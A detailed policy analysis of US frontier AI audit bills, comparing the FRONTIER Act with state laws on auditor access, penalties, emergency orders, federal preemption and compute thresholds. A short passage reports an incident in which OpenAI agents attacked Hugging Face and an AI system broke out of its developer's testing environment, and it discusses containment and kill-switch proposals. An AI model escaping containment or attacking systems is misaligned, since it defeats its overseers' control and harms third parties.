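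The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims must show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They cannot demand documents from the IVO until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be liable.

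Some protection makes practical sense because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and then face claims for billions. Insurers might therefore refuse to cover it, and qualified firms might stay out of the market. But a limit on damages, or immunity only for ordinary mistakes, would have addressed much of that problem. This bill would probably shield even a reckless IVO from its victims' lawsuits, because recklessness falls short of acting to achieve a wrongful purpose.

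Other penalties for IVOs are also light. The bill forbids them from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for it. An IVO that lied would risk its license, and its staff could face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements to the government.

Unlike the shield in the first AI version of SB 813, the immunity does not cover developers, so victims could still sue them under any applicable law. Compliance auditors get no immunity either, unless they are also acting as IVOs.

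### Penalties for developers

A developer that refused to hire a compliance auditor or an IVO, or denied either one access, could owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a refusal that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, about 22% of average annual revenue for a company just inside the top tier. A court could impose much less. The government would not have to prove that anyone was in danger. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also ask a court to order compliance.

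The list of penalties in section 5 probably has a drafting error. It includes subsection (k), which allows state attorneys general to opt in and imposes no requirements on developers. It omits subsection (l), on keeping records, and subsection (n), on giving federal officials the unredacted report. A developer that withheld the unredacted report from the Attorney General could therefore face a court order but perhaps no fine.

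Large developers must also register with the Under Secretary. One that developed or operated a frontier model without a current disclosure statement would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. As in Illinois, a developer does not have to pass an audit, or even have one, to register.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that its developer uses only internally. This power would apply to frontier developers of any size. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

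The schedule is tight for both sides. If the Secretary served a provisional order on June 8, the developer would have until June 18 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order and decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by July 18 at the latest. The provisional order would expire after 45 days, on July 23, so the Secretary might have only five days to replace it with a final one. If it lapsed, the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

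A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding based on current facts. A developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, but generally could not challenge a provisional order there first. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A model could therefore pose a "present" risk for years without any attack being close. A court might read "imminent" to require more urgency, but until one did, IVOs would have to guess when the 72-hour duty applied. A cautious IVO might refer every model that failed its assessment.

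*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that these referrals are the only mandatory route to an emergency order, and that they cover only about five companies. Smaller developers must report incidents to the Under Secretary, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass the reports on. It also grants no power to subpoena documents. The Secretary might therefore have little more than a smaller company's own account when deciding whether to stop its model.

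### Changes from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an early June discussion draft by the same two sponsors. The draft also covered education, workforce data and cybersecurity. Its audit provisions differed considerably from those in the July bill.

| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
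| Developers that need an adequacy assessment | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Compliance audit | Twice a year, by the IVO | Once a year, by an auditor that needs no license |
| Licensing authority | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and developers | Registration fees only |
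| Publication | Combined findings from CAISI | Redacted copies of individual reports |
| Referral of imminent risks | To attorneys general within 7 days | To the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Yes |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The draft would have applied the adequacy assessment to more companies, but only temporarily. Developers would have had a year to hire an IVO, and the requirement would have expired two years later. The July bill requires this harder assessment of only a few companies and makes it permanent.

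Two smaller changes affect the quality of the assessment. The July bill removed the draft's wording that let developers impose narrowly tailored "access limitations" on an IVO, which strengthens the IVO's position. But it also dropped the requirement for a separate judgment on each category of catastrophic risk, such as weapons assistance or loss of control. Without that requirement, an IVO could give one overall opinion that hid a serious weakness in a single area.

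The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which covered independent contractors as well as employees. This could matter to individual compliance auditors who work as contractors, because developers may impose confidentiality requirements on them and section 4 gives them no express right to report a violation to the Attorney General.

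## Federal override of state audit laws and the politics of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would replace Illinois's audits with federal ones and bar other states from adding their own. Its sponsors paired federal audits with a ban on state audits because Republicans who wanted to stop state AI laws had failed when they offered nothing in return. Many of the groups that most wanted audits opposed this pairing. By December 2026, Representative Lori Trahan had released a revised bill that would keep stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, had not signed on to it.

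### Failed attempts to block state laws

A federal law can override state laws by setting a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a more drastic measure, a moratorium on state AI laws that would be enforced through broadband funding, with no federal rules to replace them. Republicans including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were among its strongest opponents, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from that summer's budget bill.

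Supporters next tried the annual defense bill, but *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that this failed too. The article also said that Leading the Future, a well-funded political group backed by some of Silicon Valley's largest investors, wanted to block state laws in favor of a federal framework.

While the defense bill was still under negotiation, the research institute LawAI concluded that any new moratorium would need to include some substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of passing. An audit requirement was an obvious candidate because safety advocates wanted one and had mostly failed to get it from the states.

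### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would override state rules.

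The order could not itself cancel any state law. Only a federal statute, a valid regulation or a court ruling can do that, and there was no federal frontier AI statute for state laws to conflict with. The government would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments, such as the claim that one state was unduly burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from farms in other states. But in 2012 it had struck down another California law on pigs and pork because a federal meat inspection statute expressly overrode it. Opponents of state AI laws therefore had good reason to want a federal statute.

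The order did little to discourage the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following summer. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. It may still sue, since New York's law does not take effect until January and Illinois's audits do not start until a year after that.

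### The Great American AI Act's three-year freeze

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill that would override state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). They released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. It offered federal transparency rules and licensed auditors in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model.

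Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft made no distinction between federalizing state laws and preempting them. The office also acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

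Bullock, a legal researcher who favored a federal framework, thought the freeze would go much further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Courts usually look at what a law does rather than how its drafters label it, so a chatbot rule that companies could satisfy only by retraining the chatbots might count as regulating development. Bullock expected Texas and Colorado to lose parts of their AI laws, and thought some states' child safety rules could be at risk. The freeze would do more harm through the laws it kept states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous.

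Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Bullock quoted the House Democrats' AI commission as saying the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft turned the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had already started advertising in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified overriding the states.

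Some conservatives objected too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House had been skeptical of placing strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The case for a single federal audit

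The sponsors mainly argued that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. This argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws are very similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions also closely tracked them. A company that already complied with all three would have saved little from the override in its first year, but would have gained protection from later state laws.

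Bullock's better argument was about competence. Illinois gives no agency express power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors may compete for developers' business by being the least troublesome. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of bad auditors. He also pointed out that xAI had complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that the state had no realistic way to make xAI improve it.

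This is a strong case for federal audits, but it doesn't require a ban on state ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought that federal rules made most sense for model development, partly because the government was building expertise in it, but that universal preemption was probably unnecessary. Bullock would have accepted a narrow exchange in which federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits replaced state rules on the same subjects.

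### What section 9 would displace

The July bill attempted that exchange. Section 9 of the text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary from the same office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets.

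| State measure | Likely effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audits | Overridden |
| Duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports | Overridden |
| Duties to report safety incidents to the state | Overridden |
| California's approval of IVOs under SB 813 | Probably survives, since no developer has to use one |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably survive, since they are not among the three areas |
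| Laws protecting children from harmful AI systems | Expressly preserved |
| Rules for AI that state governments buy or use | Expressly preserved |

The last exception might let Illinois require an audit of any developer that wants to sell to its agencies, though a developer would probably argue that this amounts to the forbidden audit requirement.

Developers and states could disagree about the word "new." A developer would read it to mean any duty beyond the federal ones. A state might argue that it covers only duties created after the federal law, which would spare SB 53. The sponsors' summary supports the developer's reading, as does the ban on enforcing such laws, not just adopting them. Illinois would be in a weak position even under the state's reading, because a developer could argue that an audit duty that first applies in 2028 is new.

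Section 9 might also leave states free to impose stricter safety rules while stopping them from checking compliance. A state could arguably still enact a duty like SB 1047's, to take reasonable care against critical harm, because that is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. But the state could not make a developer hire an outsider to verify that it had done so, because section 9 covers outside checks of compliance with any requirement related to catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

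ARI worried that the override could extend to laws that protect patients and consumers. The clause on incident reporting partly supports this concern. It covers "safety or security incidents" in general and lists the material failure of a safety measure as an example, without limiting this to catastrophic risk. The override might therefore apply to a state rule that requires developers to report dangerous errors by a medical chatbot. The drafters could fix this by adding "catastrophic risk" to the clause.

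### What would happen to Illinois's audits

Section 9 has no delayed start and no expiry date. If Congress enacted the July text on July 1, 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement that day, six months before the first developers had to retain an auditor under that requirement. Large developers would then have until July 1, 2028, to hire a federal compliance auditor and publish a federal framework, and in the meantime no state could make them publish a framework.

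ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would be immediate, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. That is a fair criticism of the adequacy assessments, which can't begin until the government has licensed someone to do them. It applies less to the compliance audits, which need no license and would start only about six months later than in Illinois.

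Some companies that need an auditor under Illinois law would not have to be audited at all. Section 9 protects every AI developer from state audit requirements, but the federal requirement applies only to developers that meet both its revenue and spending thresholds.

The exchange might still be worthwhile in the case of the largest developers, since they would face an assessment of their safeguards that Illinois does not require. The simplest improvement would be to delay the override until the first federal audits were complete, and to limit it to companies that had undergone one. The Illinois law already takes a similar approach by letting developers follow federal rules instead if those rules require audits at least as strict. Section 9 would override the state's law without meeting that condition.

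### The sponsors and the companies

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill with the four colleagues, two from each party, who had backed the June draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives their reasons. Obernolte wanted clear rules that would keep the country ahead in AI, and Trahan wanted a single national standard that developers could build on. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared startups. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft so that others could improve it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

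OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement on September 15. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that it was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expressed support only for "parts" of the bill, which did not commit the company to the rest, such as the emergency orders that could halt a model or the fines of up to $1 million a day. OpenAI had argued since its campaign against SB 1047 that frontier safety was a federal matter, so a national audit requirement fit its earlier position.

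Other companies' views must be inferred from their actions elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive had argued in June that third-party testing should be mandatory for the most powerful models, which goes further than the FRONTIER Act, and the company had supported state laws in California and Illinois. Google and Meta agreed to outside auditors in the voluntary White House accord, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept a legal duty.

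The July bill would also restrain the federal government, which gave developers another reason to like it. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which according to Bullock forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders in section 8. A company subject to such an order would receive the reasons for it, a hearing and eventually judicial review. The government might still avoid these limits by giving a different ground for its order, such as espionage.

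Some state officials were open to federal rules. Newsom called for national regulation when he signed SB 813, and New York's new AI office can accept federal standards in place of its own. These positions are compatible with federal minimum standards, but they don't imply that either state would accept a federal law barring stricter state rules.

### The Hugging Face incident

News of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face broke the week the bill was introduced. Obernolte and Trahan had already been negotiating most of the bill's main provisions for months, but the attack gave supporters a concrete example. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

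Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Subramanyam asked in August for a September committee vote and new language on containment. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it. The July text addresses this only indirectly, by requiring developers to report a loss of control and to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks. A developer that had promised little about isolating its test systems could still pass its compliance audit. A specific containment duty would give the auditor a firmer requirement to check.

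The incident also helped move the debate beyond the transparency rules that had satisfied most legislators a year earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal cited it in their September letter. That month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender described a burst of bipartisan cooperation in response, including a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

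### Opposition from the Speaker and the president

House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He said Congress should not "smother American innovation". Trump went further in a September 14 social media post, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He argued that strong regulation could bankrupt the industry and that China did not intend to restrain its own companies.

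The president's position was less consistent in practice. He signed the accord with six AI companies two weeks later, and by December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. His administration had accepted the case for outside auditors, but not for a statute requiring them. A statute would be harder for the companies or a later president to abandon.

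### Competing talks in the Senate

The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have a Senate companion. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on their own bill, which Semafor described as the only viable option before 2027. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their bill would have created a duty of care for developers, overridden state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court.

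The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on private bodies. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

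### After the November elections

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. The House's history of the bill showed no hearing, markup or vote by September 9, and the bill appears to have advanced no further since. Congress found it easier to agree on voluntary measures. In June, the House Science Committee had voted 29 to 0 for a bill on voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data for AI. Even so, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

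Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which has changed what the sponsors of AI bills need to offer. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that none of the three leading frontier AI bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable shift. Under such a bill, Illinois could keep any audit requirements stricter than the federal ones.

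The revision removes the main objection of safety groups and many Democrats, but it also removes what Obernolte had wanted from the deal. Trahan says the two are still talking. One of the rival bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, even though it would not override state laws. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Any of these bills would need far more Republican support, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes until his term ends in January 2029.

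Senate Democrats were already debating how to act quickly in the new Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). H.R. 9925 is very unlikely to become law before it lapses on January 3. If it lapses, Trahan would have to reintroduce it under a new number and send it back through committee. If she needs more Republican votes, a narrower override could return, perhaps with the start and expiry dates that the July text lacked.

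## Access, confidentiality and penalties compared across the bills

Among these bills, only S. 2938 lists model weights as something an evaluator can demand. It and the FRONTIER Act are the only two that impose daily penalties on developers that refuse. The laws already enacted are weaker on both points. Every bill except SB 813 relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it.

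The table covers each bill's final text or, for the two bills still in Congress, the text as introduced. It leaves out Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act and the audit clauses that California and New York dropped.

| Bill | Developers covered | Evaluator | Access | Protection of secrets | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Any with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Auditor the developer chooses | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | Developer redacts the public report; Attorney General can demand the full one | Court order; a fine only with harm or an imminent threat |
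| SB 53, California (law) | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | None required | None | Developer redacts what it publishes | None, unless its framework promised access |
| RAISE Act, New York (law) | Same as SB 53 | None required | None | Developer redacts what it publishes | None, unless its framework promised access |
| SB 315, Illinois (law) | Same as SB 53 | Auditor the developer chooses | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Developer sets security rules and redacts the report, even for officials | Up to $1 million for having no audit; unclear for withholding records |
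| S. 2938, Congress (pending) | Any above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Anything "necessary", including weights, code and training data | No rules | At least $1 million a day |
| SB 813, California (law) | Any AI developer that volunteers | State-approved IVO | Whatever the contract allows | Contract terms | None |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress (pending) | Above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests | Auditor the developer chooses; also a licensed IVO for the largest | Materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" | Developer sets security rules; federal officials can read full IVO reports | Up to $1 million a day |

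Another New York bill would add outside verification of developers' frameworks to the RAISE Act. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a verifier as anyone the developer hires for the job except its own affiliates. Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer is stricter.

### What counts as necessary

The private-audit bills mostly give the auditor whatever access the audit requires, so access depends on the auditor's task. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises. If the developer's framework includes a promise to test for chemical weapons risks, the auditor needs the test record and perhaps little else. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act has to judge whether the safeguards work, which it can hardly do without using the model. "Reasonably necessary" access is therefore much broader for the IVO than for the Illinois auditor.

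S. 2938 also limits requests to what is "necessary", but it names the weights, code and training data as examples. These examples rule out the argument, available under the FRONTIER Act, that Congress never meant to include weights. A developer could still argue that a particular test does not require them.

Regulators could widen access under the FRONTIER Act without a new statute, because the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments. If those requirements included testing a version of the model without safeguards, an IVO could show that it needed access to that version. Illinois has no agency with a similar power to define the auditor's work.

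### Who restricts access, and who settles a dispute

Developers make the first decision about access under every bill that relies on private evaluators. In Illinois they can impose security rules without showing that the rules are proportionate. The FRONTIER Act lets them do the same with compliance auditors, but requires restrictions on an IVO to be narrowly tailored. SB 1047 had no clause on security rules, though a developer could have disputed whether a document was "necessary". Under SB 813 the contract between the two sides sets access, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

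Under S. 2938, by contrast, the Secretary of Energy decides what to request, and the developer has no express power to set conditions.

Under most of these bills, courts ultimately decide disputes over access, but the statute usually doesn't let the evaluator sue. Only the state Attorney General can sue under the Illinois law, and might learn of the problem months later, from a redacted report that the developer sends. An IVO could refer a violation to the US Attorney General while still working on its evaluation, and the US Attorney General could ask for a court order.

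These procedures matter because they affect who gains from delay. In Illinois, the developer gains, because it can keep the disputed document until there is a ruling. Under S. 2938, the developer could owe another $1 million for each day of a dispute it lost, which might force it to hand over material it had good reason to protect. A quick ruling by a neutral official would be fairer to both sides, but none of the bills provides one for access disputes.

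The FRONTIER Act provides a procedure for disputes over redactions, with a 30-day review by the Under Secretary. The House text applies it only to IVO reports, not to compliance audits. Congress could extend the procedure to disputes over access, perhaps with a shorter deadline, and let the Under Secretary pause the daily fine for a developer that objected in good faith.

### Redaction in practice

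A voluntary assessment from November 2026 shows how much a developer might remove. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and in return could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

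The evidence missing from METR's report sounds like a trade secret, which a developer may redact under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, so neither would guarantee the public much more than METR's readers got. The FRONTIER Act would do more for officials, because the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's full report. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General demand a full report. Illinois officials have no clear right to see the redacted evidence.

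METR's agreement was better than the statutes in one respect, because METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Illinois law has the developer explain its own redactions. The FRONTIER Act requires the public version of an IVO's report to explain redactions, but it does not expressly let the IVO say how much of its conclusion depends on the redacted passages. Legislators could add that right without exposing any secrets.

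### The cost of a 30-day refusal

Suppose that over the past three years a developer had $20 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI. It has also trained a model using $200 million worth of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, that buys 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the common threshold. The developer's revenue averages about $6.7 billion a year, so it meets every size test in these bills.

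Its evaluator asks for the internal records of a chemical weapons test, and the developer refuses for 30 days before handing them over. This is its first violation. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no imminent threat. Under the bills' penalty clauses, it would owe:

- SB 1047: no fine. The refusal would have violated the audit clause, but the percentage penalty required harm or an imminent threat. With either, the maximum would have been 10% of $200 million, or $20 million.
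- SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as enacted: nothing, because neither requires an evaluator. If the developer's framework had promised an evaluator these records, breaking that promise could cost up to $1 million in California, and probably the same in New York.
- SB 315: probably nothing, and at most $1 million.
- S. 2938: at least $30 million, or 30 days at a minimum of $1 million. The bill does not name test records, but it covers detailed information about "other aspects" of the system.
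- SB 813: nothing. The IVO could enforce only its contract.
- FRONTIER Act: up to $30 million for refusing the IVO. If the developer also refused its compliance auditor for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million more.

The audit clauses that California and New York dropped would have allowed very different fines. SB 53's clause of July 2025 would normally have allowed a fine of up to $100,000, and the RAISE Act's A print up to $10 million. The RAISE Act's first print set the maximum at 5% of computing cost, which would also be $10 million for a developer whose only frontier model cost $200 million in computing.

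The Illinois figure is uncertain because the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text does not mention withholding records. In this example, the developer eventually hands over the records, so the auditor can still finish the audit. Even if a court treated a permanent refusal as a failure to have the audit, the maximum for a first violation would be $1 million, regardless of how many days the refusal lasted.

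In this example, $30 million is the minimum fine under S. 2938 and the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. A judge who thought the developer had made an honest mistake could set the FRONTIER Act fine at $300,000. Under S. 2938, the judge would have to impose at least $30 million and could impose far more, because the bill sets no upper limit.

The minimum could be higher still, because S. 2938 also bans a developer from deploying a system while the developer is out of compliance. If this developer kept selling its model during the 30 days, the government could argue that refusing and selling were separate violations, with a combined minimum fine of $60 million. The text is unclear on whether the fines would be added together.

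The total penalty under the FRONTIER Act could be less than $30 million even if a judge imposed the full daily amount. The developer must give the IVO "timely" access, so it could argue that the first few days were a reasonable time to collect the records and should not count toward the penalty.

Even $30 million is less than two days' revenue for this company. If handing over the records would force it to delay a product that earned a quarter of its revenue, a month's delay would cost about $140 million in sales, so the developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine. Fines that keep growing work better here. After a year of refusal, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would reach $365 million, while the RAISE Act's A print would still have allowed only $10 million unless a court treated each refused request as a new violation.

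A court order may matter more than a fine to a wealthy developer, because defying the order is contempt of court. SB 1047, the early versions of the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all provide for such orders. The Illinois law, which contains the only audit requirement enacted so far, does not expressly provide for them, so it has only a small fine and no clear way to make a developer give access to its files.

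### The 10^26 threshold

All of these calculations assume a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California legislators proposed that threshold in 2024 to target models larger than any that then existed. Developers have since learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations.

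Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but developers spend much of it on experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

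This creates two gaps in coverage. The smaller gap affects companies that have trained at least one model above the threshold. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. Anthropic may well qualify. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several of its Opus models did not.

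But most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. Developers do not have to publish transparency reports for smaller models or include them in their frameworks. An Illinois auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without examining a widely used model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model could provide detailed information about chemical weapons.

The larger gap affects a company that never crosses the threshold. It would not have to publish a framework, admit an auditor or report incidents, regardless of its revenue. If the developer in the example had trained an equally capable model with a third of the computing, about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and had no larger one, it would owe no penalty for the refusal under any of these bills, and S. 2938 would cover none of its systems.

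### How the bills count later training

SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model with an original run of 8 × 10^25 operations and another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. SB 53 also counts computing that the developer "intends to use", according to the text on Counsel Stack, so a company can qualify before it finishes training.

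Counting later training closes a loophole, but it still does not cover the Claude models that Kaplan described. Anthropic clarified that its figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

The bills do not mention computing used for experiments or for producing training data. A developer could train a very large model, use its answers to teach a smaller one, and argue that only the smaller model's own training counts toward the threshold. The argument would probably succeed, because the smaller model is a new model and not a modification of the larger one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this only in its emergency orders. An order against a frontier model also applies to models later trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. But the Secretary of Commerce could not issue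 the initial order against a model below the threshold.

### Who could lower the threshold

SB 1047 came closest to solving this problem because a state agency would have updated its computing threshold every year. But its fixed $100 million minimum for training cost would still have exempted a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which costs $90 million at $1 per 10^18 operations.

No regulator can lower the threshold on its own under the enacted laws. California's Department of Technology and the Illinois emergency agency can only recommend that their legislatures change it. New York's new office can write rules, but it probably can't change a number in the statute. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

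The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary may only increase it. The review required every two years is likewise limited to whether an increase is warranted. Congress could fix this conflict by replacing "increase" with "change".

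The July text would also ban state audit requirements, so a state such as Illinois could not respond to Kaplan's figures by lowering its own threshold to have more models audited.

### Lowering the line or replacing it

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported in October that the company was circulating its own draft bill. David Sacks objected that the draft's 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

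Sacks's objection has merit for duties that apply to developers of every size. At the same price of $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^25 operations cost $10 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The objection is much weaker for audits, because Illinois requires an auditor only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act only for those with at least $1 billion in AI spending. Legislators could lower the compute threshold for audits alone and keep those size tests, which would cover more of the large companies' models without adding any startups.

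A lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve. An alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI has proposed that labs pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A legal threshold based on loss could therefore cover GPT-4.5 but miss the more capable o3.

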